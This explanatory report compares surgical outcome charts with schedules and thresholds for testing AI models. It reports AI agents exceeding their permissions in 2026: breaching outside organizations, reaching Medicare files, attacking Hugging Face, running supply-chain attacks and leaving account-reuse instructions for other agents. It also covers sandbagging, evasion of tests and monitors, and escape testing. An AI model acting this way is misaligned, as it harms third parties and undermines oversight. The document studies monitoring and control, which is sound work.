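Many surgeons prefer a simpler chart that keeps a running total of expected minus observed deaths. It is easy to read, because a value of 3 means three fewer deaths than expected. But the total has no upper limit, so a good surgeon can build up a large positive score that offsets later excess deaths.

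Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the two charts by simulation. The surgeon had the expected death rate of 10%, except that patients 94 to 99 all died. At patient 100, every CUSUM was above its limit, but only 32% of the simpler charts were. The simpler chart did better in one case, where the death rate was twice the expected 1% from the start. It was more likely to be over its limit at patients 25 and 50, before any credit could accumulate. Steiner and Woodall suggest showing surgeons the simpler chart and running a CUSUM in the background to raise the alarms.

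Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, combined a running total of observed minus expected complications with a CUSUM for 45 surgeons in Lyon. One surgeon finished 145 operations with 2.5 fewer serious complications than expected, but the CUSUM detected two periods of deterioration, ending at operations 52 and 90, with about five avoidable complications in total. It also detected three periods of improvement. Five changes in 14 months is a lot for one surgeon, and some may be false alarms.

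Cordier and colleagues could detect changes within 145 operations because they counted all major complications, not just deaths, and these followed 19% of operations. In the earlier example, if the acceptable and poor rates were 10% and 20% instead of 2% and 4%, a limit of 3 would detect the change after roughly 50 operations instead of 290. False alarms would come about every 580 operations, or every 12 years at 50 operations a year.

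### National programs

Many national programs still review each year's results after the year has ended. In Germany, hospitals submit their data by the end of the following February, and the regulator compares each hospital's yearly average with a national target. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) reports that up to a year and a half can pass between an event and any response. Some programs monitor results continuously. Cordier and colleagues cite a mandatory British scheme for kidney transplant centers and a study that used risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to follow 30-day deaths in Danish hospitals.

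Hubig and colleagues tested CUSUM charts on quality measures from Bavarian hospitals. They set each limit to give a fixed false-alarm probability over a year, because they thought clinicians would find this easier to choose than an average run length. A small hospital had seven cases a year for a typical measure. For one complication in premature babies, which had a failure probability of 1.25%, the lowest possible limit was one failure. They report false alarms in about 15% of simulated years, although the binomial formula gives 8% for seven cases. For low-risk patients having surgery on a neck artery, the method set the limit at zero for small hospitals, so the chart raised an alarm after every patient. Most charts for small hospitals failed to detect a real decline within the year.

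A national program must also allow for the number of surgeons it monitors. Suppose that all 742 colon cancer surgeons in Harrison and colleagues' data did the median 55 operations in three years, and that each had a CUSUM with a limit of 3, designed to detect a rise in the death rate from 3% to 6%. A surgeon whose death rate doubled would go undetected for about ten years on average. Even if every surgeon's death rate stayed at 3%, there would be about six false alarms a year across the program.

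Both Walker and colleagues and Harrison and colleagues recommend judging hospitals or teams instead of individuals when operations are few. Pooling results can hide one poor performer, as it can with valves, and for rare operations even a hospital may have too few cases. *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery*, a national study of liver and pancreas operations, calculated how bad a hospital's results must be to stand out. For removal of the head of the pancreas, the benchmark death rate was 2.7%. A hospital that did the required minimum of 20 a year would stand out over two years only if its death rate exceeded 14.2%. A hospital that did 100 a year would stand out at about 7%.

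## AI capability evaluations: how often developers test and what starts a new test

Results go out of date faster for AI models than for surgeons, whose operations from two years ago are still useful evidence. A developer's latest model can do things its two-year-old model could not, so a test of the older model is poor evidence about the newer one. Developers therefore have to decide how often to test again, and which events should start a new test before the next one is due.

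A *dangerous-capability evaluation* measures whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Testers give the model tasks that resemble parts of the harmful activity and compare its score with a level chosen in advance. In the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety policy, the biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. To bring out everything the model can do, testers use a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings, with the best available *scaffold* (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps).

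Here, a model "fails" if its score reaches the alarm level, however many runs it takes to measure that score. One clear failure is enough for an alarm because an ability persists once a model has it, just as a seized valve stays seized. But a seized valve doesn't get worse before the next test, whereas a developer's newest model usually becomes more capable.

### What starts an evaluation

Some rules are based on the calendar. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must include evaluations of each model it covers. It describes the models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so the latest report may be seven months out of date just before the next one appears.

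Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between Risk Reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public, or if it internally uses a model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research. In the second case, it has 30 days after determining that the model meets this description. The policy doesn't give a number for "significantly", so the company has to judge each case. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, notes that Risk Reports go further than system cards, the documents that accompany new models, because they also assess the overall risk.

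OpenAI has no fixed interval. It tests before any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger level not covered by existing safeguards. Its examples are:

- a new frontier model for outside users;
- an AI agent, even one used only inside the company, that is substantially more capable than earlier systems;
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them train it further;
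- a small update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable.

OpenAI may also test during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. Of the framework's two danger levels, *High* requires safeguards before deployment, and *Critical* also requires them during development. OpenAI has added more safety reviews since the framework appeared. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside users. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

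The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (explained below) and after every three months of further training. The 2025 revisions call for regular testing and set an alert threshold meant to warn the company if a model may reach a danger level before the next test.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to evaluate a model fully before release and to run lighter tests at trigger points, such as an amount of training compute or a change in who can use the model. They also agree to update the safety report for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

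In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published an explanation of how its practices fit this law and the EU code. Illinois SB 315 adds a yearly audit from 2028. A year is a long time between tests of a fast-growing capability, but a yearly audit may be frequent enough to check whether a company follows its own procedures. Anthropic already plans to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year.

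### Testing by growth instead of by date

A developer can also decide when to test based on growth in compute. At the time of Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Anthropic said that it tested at regular intervals as training compute increased. *Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

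Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements, whichever came first. The company used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better measure of those improvements. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. If the pace doubles, to 81-fold a year, the fourfold increase comes first, and the test interval shortens to 3.8 months without a change to the rule.

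Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold buffer between the current model and the danger level. Testing at every fourfold increase leaves room for a further 1.5-fold increase while the company responds, which takes about 2.2 months at ninefold growth a year.

The company found this hard to put into practice. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it had not explicitly designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its methods. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late under the original three-month limit. In 2024, it dropped the numerical buffer and extended the limit to six months, because frequent deadlines had left too little time to test thoroughly and improve its methods. Version 3 of the policy has no compute trigger either.

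### How far below the danger level the alarm must be

If capability grows between tests, an alarm set at the danger level will usually come too late. Suppose capability doubles every d months, tests are T months apart and a response takes R months. In the worst case, the model scores just below the alarm level A, and the developer doesn't test again for T months. By then, capability has grown by a factor of 2^(T/d). While the developer prepares its safeguards, capability grows by another factor of 2^(R/d). To keep the model at or below the danger level D throughout, the alarm must stand no higher than

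A = D / 2^((T + R)/d)

With d = 4, T = 6 and R = 2, the exponent is 2, so the alarm must be set at a quarter of the danger level. With yearly tests (T = 12), the exponent is 3.5, and the alarm must be set at about an eleventh of the danger level.

The table gives the highest safe alarm level as a percentage of the danger level, for a response that takes two months.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6.5 months |
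|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 63% | 71% | 81% |
| 1 month | 50% | 59% | 73% |
| 3 months | 31% | 42% | 59% |
| 6 months | 16% | 25% | 43% |
| 12 months | 4% | 9% | 22% |

Even with continuous testing, the alarm has to be set below the danger level, because the response takes time. If the developer stops training as soon as the alarm goes off, its own model stops improving and the response time, R, drops out of the formula. With tests every six months and a four-month doubling time, this raises the highest safe alarm level from 25% to 35% of the danger level. OpenAI's rule for its Critical level similarly requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

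The drawback of a low alarm level is that most alarms come earlier than necessary. Capability takes T + R months to grow from the alarm level to the danger level, and it crosses the alarm level an average of T/2 months before the next test. The safeguards are therefore ready an average of T/2 months before capability reaches the danger level, which is three months early with six-monthly tests and six months early with yearly ones. A developer that tests rarely must either accept early alarms or take more risk.

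The definitions of some danger levels add a further delay. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, self-improvement is Critical when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. If the company waited three months for confirmation, its models would improve as much in that time as they would in 15 months at the 2024 pace. The framework also includes an earlier indicator, a research agent better than any human scientist, which can provide a warning before the acceleration has lasted that long.

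### Estimates of the doubling time

The best-known estimates of d come from METR, an American research organization. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. Measured from 2019, it was about 196 days, or six and a half months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave 4.2 months for a version of the measure that requires success 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave roughly four months.

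The choice between these estimates affects whether the alarm comes in time. A developer that tests every six months and assumes a doubling time of 6.5 months can set the alarm at 43% of the danger level. But if the true doubling time is four months, a model that scores just below the alarm reaches the danger level after 4.9 months, before the next test, and is at 1.7 times that level by the time the response is complete. Measurement errors have a smaller effect. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to about 1.3 months of growth at a four-month doubling time.

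A more serious limitation is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a developer puts the danger level at 100 hours of skilled work, with six-monthly tests and a four-month doubling time, the alarm must be set at 25 hours. METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", so the true value could be above or below that alarm.

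Developers can raise the alarm whenever tests can't rule out that a model has reached a given capability level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, the company concluded after a few days of evaluations that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It imposed stricter controls before it had a final answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days later, after more evaluations.

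Testing whether a model has reached a capability level becomes less informative when the tests can rule out very little. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model could do that work.

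The formula also needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful. An exam score of 80% doesn't show twice the ability of a score of 40%, and many danger levels are descriptions rather than numbers, such as meaningful help for a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI translates these descriptions into "indicative thresholds", scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached the level. Time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they offer little guidance on how fast scores on biology tests will rise.

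### New tools and sudden jumps

Smooth doubling is only an approximation. In 2024, Anthropic accepted rough predictions instead of a precise buffer, partly because capability was then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

A model can also become more capable without new training. Someone may find a better way to prompt it, connect it to new tools or let it try a problem many times. OpenAI therefore treats any single evaluation as a lower bound on what users may later get from a model. Incomplete tests underestimate a model's capabilities even more. Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, although it judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low.

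If a new tool could double a model's capability overnight, the alarm level must be half as high as before. With d = 4, T = 6 and R = 2, it drops from a quarter of the danger level to an eighth. More frequent tests don't remove this extra factor of two, because the jump may come the day after a test and take the model past both levels. Testing the model with the new tool before users get it does help, which is why a change in access belongs on OpenAI's list of triggers. The developer can't do this for a tool that outsiders invent after release, so it also needs the lower alarm level.

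The time between reaching two danger levels gives a rough idea of how fast a model line can advance. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and rated Astra Critical seven months later. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the same step between two successive specialized models, from GPT-5.6 Cyber at High to GPT-6 Cyber at Critical. If a company tested only once a year, its models could have reached both levels between one test and the next.

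### How long incidents stayed hidden in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show that developers can take weeks or months to discover what their models have done. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. As with pumps and valves, the tests themselves caused harm. The evaluations dated back to April, according to the news agency Anadolu's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The time from April to July is an upper limit on how long the breaches went undetected, because the company may have discovered them before it disclosed them.

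An OpenAI agent gained access to files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. OpenAI learned of this only in August. From 11 to 13 July, a large group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested the allegation yet.

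If a developer reviewed its records every four months, incidents would stay hidden for two months on average. An average of known cases leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, so it probably understates the delay. If capability doubles every four months, a model line becomes 41% more capable in two months. A developer therefore has to include the hidden time in R or T when it sets its alarm.

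Reporting deadlines don't limit this delay. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but both periods begin when the developer becomes aware of the event. Anthropic's 30-day limit for analyzing a riskier internal model also starts only when the company determines that the model is riskier. A developer that rarely checks can therefore meet all of these deadlines months after the problem arose.

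More capability evaluations might not have found these incidents sooner. In the Anthropic case, evaluations were already running, and the evidence was in records of what the models had done during them. A developer therefore has to decide both how often to measure what a model can do and how often to check what it has done.

### Continuous monitoring

OpenAI responded by monitoring some activity continuously. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on the runs it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run or every use of a model with tools. In the new system, simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every *token*, a word or piece of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These review the model's actions and its available reasoning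 for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.

The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A second system, Control Room, makes sure that the work stops. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how every research job must repeatedly ask Control Room for permission to generate more output. After a decision to stop a job, the model can continue for at most 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

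There is some evidence that monitoring shortens the delay, though it comes from one case reported by the company that built the monitor. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI credits its monitor with finding an incident in September in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network settings. The company paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

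An hour from detection to pause is very short compared with two months, but incidents the monitor doesn't detect can stay hidden as long as before. If the monitor catches 90% of incidents within an hour and the rest are found only at a review every six months, the average hidden time is about nine days, almost all of it due to the missed 10%. If the monitor catches 99%, the average falls to about one day. Better coverage therefore helps more than a faster response, as with an incomplete valve test.

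OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors. False alarms also take up staff time. If a company monitors 10,000 jobs a day and wrongly raises a serious alert for one in 10,000, staff deal with one false alarm a day. If there is one real incident a month, only about 3% of alerts are genuine, and staff may start to clear them too quickly. The stages reduce this problem because a more powerful investigator can dismiss a false signal before anyone receives an alert.

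Stricter controls also slow development. OpenAI reports that the new security requirements have brought great cost and delay to its research, and some Astra work was still on hold in mid-August. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common industry standards. Anthropic similarly argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

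### What scheduled tests can still find

Monitoring covers only what models actually do, so it misses a model's ability to help someone design a weapon if nobody has asked for that help. In a scheduled evaluation, testers ask for it, using a version of the model that rarely refuses. The developer also gets the result before release, when it can still withhold the model.

Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six because a good evaluation takes time. Under the formula, the three extra months lower the highest safe alarm level by a factor of 1.7 at a four-month doubling time, or about 1.4 at a doubling time of 6.5 months. The longer interval is worthwhile on safety grounds only if rushed tests would underestimate capability by more than that factor. Anthropic has not published an estimate of that error, so whether the extra time made up for the longer gap is hard to tell.

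Developers can avoid part of this tradeoff by using two kinds of test. OpenAI runs automated evaluations before every covered deployment and adds slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts, when it needs more evidence. The automated tests keep T short, and the deep dives show whether those tests' scores can be trusted.

A scheduled test is less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI calls deliberate underperformance *sandbagging* and plans to respond with better methods or a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Monitoring a model's ordinary work helps because there is no separate test for which it could change its behavior.

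Monitors also need scheduled tests, just as a valve that diagnoses itself still needs a proof test. A monitor that follows a model's written reasoning works well only if the model writes down its intention to cheat. OpenAI therefore evaluates how easy each model is to monitor, during training and before deployment. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research systems to check that the containment works.

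In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a first industry-wide limit. According to Anews, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model before they build a more powerful one. To compare models, they would use *perplexity*, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and could trigger new tests, as effective compute once did for Anthropic. However, a small improvement in prediction may bring a large change in a dangerous skill, or none, so developers can use perplexity only to decide when to test, not to judge whether a model is safe.

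### Evaluators inside the company

Outside experts usually see a model shortly before release or read about it afterwards. Anthropic requires an external review in two cases. The first is when a Risk Report on a model that meets the company's threshold for automated AI research leaves out information important for judging the risk. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests a review. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, by which time the information may be two months old.

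*Embedded evaluators* work with the developer's internal systems over a longer period, so they can examine what happens between releases. ITPro describes OpenAI's agreements with four organizations:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the existing safeguards would notice;
- METR carries out separate assessments of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run;
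- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training;
- Goodfire analyzes models while they are still in training.

Depending on the assessment, outside assessors may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. They can then check parts of the process that no scheduled evaluation covers, including whether a monitor has missed something. This access also exposes sensitive information to more people and takes up company researchers' time.

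Outside evaluators' independence is harder to secure than their access. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. An evaluator that depends on the company for future access has a reason to soften its criticism. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. They may publish what they find, subject to confidentiality.

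## Rare misbehaviour in AI models: how many runs, and how many failures allowed

A model's misbehaviour, unlike its abilities, can be intermittent. The model may follow its instructions in 999 runs and break them in the next. Misbehaviour here means an action that nobody authorized and the user would not want, such as attacking a computer outside a security exercise.

Testers can run a model hundreds of times in one session without wearing it out, whereas 300 quarterly tests of a valve take 75 years. Each run is a test, which the model fails if it misbehaves. The developer has to choose how many runs each batch needs and how many failures should trigger an alarm.

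### Choosing the batch size and the threshold

Suppose a developer can accept a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs but wants to catch one that misbehaves once in 50. In 300 independent runs, the acceptable model fails 0.3 times on average and the bad one fails six times. If two or more failures trigger an alarm, the binomial formula gives a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 98% chance of catching the bad model (the test's power).

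The table gives the chance of an alarm for other batches, including for a model between the two.

| Runs | Alarm at | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 200 | Fails 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 failure | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 100 | 2 failures | 0.5% | 9% | 60% |
| 300 | 2 failures | 4% | 44% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 4 failures | 2% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 7 failures | 3% | 99% | over 99.9% |

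A batch of 300 runs will probably miss a model that misbehaves once in 200 runs. Lowering the threshold to one failure would catch it 78% of the time but raise the false-alarm probability to 26%. More runs improve both figures.

Testers can stop as soon as the second failure occurs, because later runs cannot cancel the alarm. For the bad model, that happens after 100 runs on average. Stopping early on a clean record is riskier, since a model that misbehaves once in 200 runs has a 61% chance of no failures in the first 100. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a program, optstop, that ends sampling when an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that optstop cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97% on public benchmarks. The program requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, and the accompanying paper, *Knowing When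 to Stop*, explains that rare successes matter most in that range. Requiring more data also makes sense when misbehavior is rare.

In large batches, another model usually judges each run. If this grader misses a fifth of the failures, the power of the 300-run batch falls only from 98% to 95%. Wrongly flagging clean runs does more damage. If the grader flags one clean run in 1,000, a perfect model has the same 4% chance of triggering an alarm as a model with an acceptable failure rate, so staff should read each flagged run before counting it as a failure.

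### The price of a very low rate

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 clean runs to support a claim that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 runs. The developer needs about 47,000 runs if one failure is allowed, and 63,000 if two are. A good model is more likely to pass the larger tests. For example, a model that misbehaves once in 30,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure, but a 65% chance of failing no more than twice in 63,000.

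Such numbers are affordable for short questions, but much less so for long tasks. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that models had to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take 19 days on 1,000 copies of the network.

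Twelve runs were plenty for measuring the ability, since all 12 succeeded, which puts the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. But if testers had looked for misbehavior in the same 12 runs and found none, they could only have concluded, with the same confidence, that its rate was below 22%.

### Many runs in few scenarios

A batch of 300 runs seldom contains 300 different situations. Testers may write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times. Suppose a model is safe in three-quarters of all possible scenarios and misbehaves in a quarter of its runs in the rest. Its overall failure probability is 6.25%, so 300 independent runs would almost certainly expose the misbehaviour. But there is a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that all ten scenarios are safe, and then 300 clean runs give no information about the scenarios where the model misbehaves.

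How much evidence is lost depends on the *within-scenario correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if they always end the same way. In the example it is 0.2. With n runs in total and m runs per scenario, correlation multiplies the variance of the failure count by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing by this factor gives the effective number of runs:

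n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 300 runs are split evenly across ten scenarios, and the correlation between runs in the same scenario is 0.2, the effective sample size is 300/(1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 44. If no run fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is then about 7%, compared with 1% if all 300 runs were independent.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective number | Upper bound after no failures |
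|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |

More runs of the same ten scenarios barely help, because the effective number of runs cannot exceed 10/0.2, or 50. Writing new scenarios is more work, but it is the only way to lower the bound much.

The formula is an approximation. If the failure probability varied smoothly between scenarios (following a beta distribution) with the same correlation, the bound would be closer to 3% than 7%. Testers who have seen no failures rarely know which pattern applies, so planning with the higher figure is safer.

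Correlation also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs overall, but only in one scenario out of 100, where it does so a tenth of the time. If the ten scenarios tested include one like this, the model will probably fail at least twice in it. Overall, the 300-run batch has about an 8% chance of a false alarm, instead of the 4% it would have if the runs were independent. Testers should therefore record how many scenarios produced failures as well as how many runs did.

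### AISI's live test of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which the runs were clearly not independent. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

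The table adds exact binomial intervals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

These intervals are too narrow because the runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI concluded that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. If the later agents acted only because of what the first agent left, the nine runs are closer to one event than to nine.

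The test conditions also raised the rate. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several that they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison found the result unsurprising given the open connection and missing filters, and was more surprised that AISI had not restricted network access. AISI accepts that its setup contributed, but notes that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. The 8% rate is therefore specific to this test and does not carry over directly to ordinary use.

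### The September comparison

AISI then studied the problem in a simulation, where other language models stood in for the computers and people that the agent dealt with. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) states that no action could reach the real world and that the filters were off again. The testers looked for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others use.

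GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits their percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even with so few runs, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two models were equally prone to attack and the runs were independent. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took that reply as approval.

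OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. It gave them difficult or impossible tasks modeled on the July attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported that Sol had gone beyond the permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Together with AISI's July study of cheating, reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), this gives four different rates for Sol:

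| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Unsanctioned action on the internet | 3% |
| AISI, simulation | Completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% |
| AISI, cheating study | Attempt at any out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal | 12.6% |
| OpenAI, after Hugging Face | Going beyond the permitted targets | 48% |

A threshold of two failures in 300 runs would mean something different in each of these tests, so a developer has to choose the scenarios and define what counts as a failure before setting a threshold.

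### From a small test to millions of users

Even a well-chosen test batch is tiny compared with real use. If a model handles a billion requests a day, a failure probability of one in 10,000 means 100,000 failures a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

Jones and colleagues replace the pass or failure of each run with a measurement, as condition monitoring does for nuclear valves. A model's answers vary, so a request that it normally refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers call this chance the request's *elicitation probability* and estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible words, or by repeating the request many times.

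The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them, with the logarithm of n on the other axis, where a score belongs to the top one request in n.
3. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

A straight line on this scale means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If the top request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the top one in 1,000 has 0.001, −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. After three more tenfold increases in n, −ln p is 2.9 for the top request in a million, which is an elicitation probability of about 5%. Testers can therefore use 1,000 requests to predict that a rarer request will draw out the behavior about once in 20 tries, even though no request in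 the test did so more than about once in 1,000.

In experiments with Claude models from 2024, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true highest risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all the test and deployment sizes, the share was 72%. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make an unsafe model look safe. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution.

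The straight line is an assumption about the tail, the few requests with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel. The fit uses only ten points. If the factor in the example were 0.7 instead of 0.75, the forecast for the top request in a million would be 9%, and if it were 0.8, the forecast would be 3%.

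The tail may also contain a kind of request that the test missed. If one request in 50,000 reliably triggers the behavior, a test of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including one. If it includes none, the ten highest scores don't reflect that kind of request at all. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests in the test and in use come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold.

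### Predicted and observed rates

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) later compared forecasts with what happened after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a new one. Their forecast for each kind of misbehavior was the share of new answers that showed it. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior.

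Over three releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. It was right 92% of the time for the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also covered, while those tests were right 54% of the time.

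Correlation across many kinds of misbehavior makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it mostly reflects that some kinds are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

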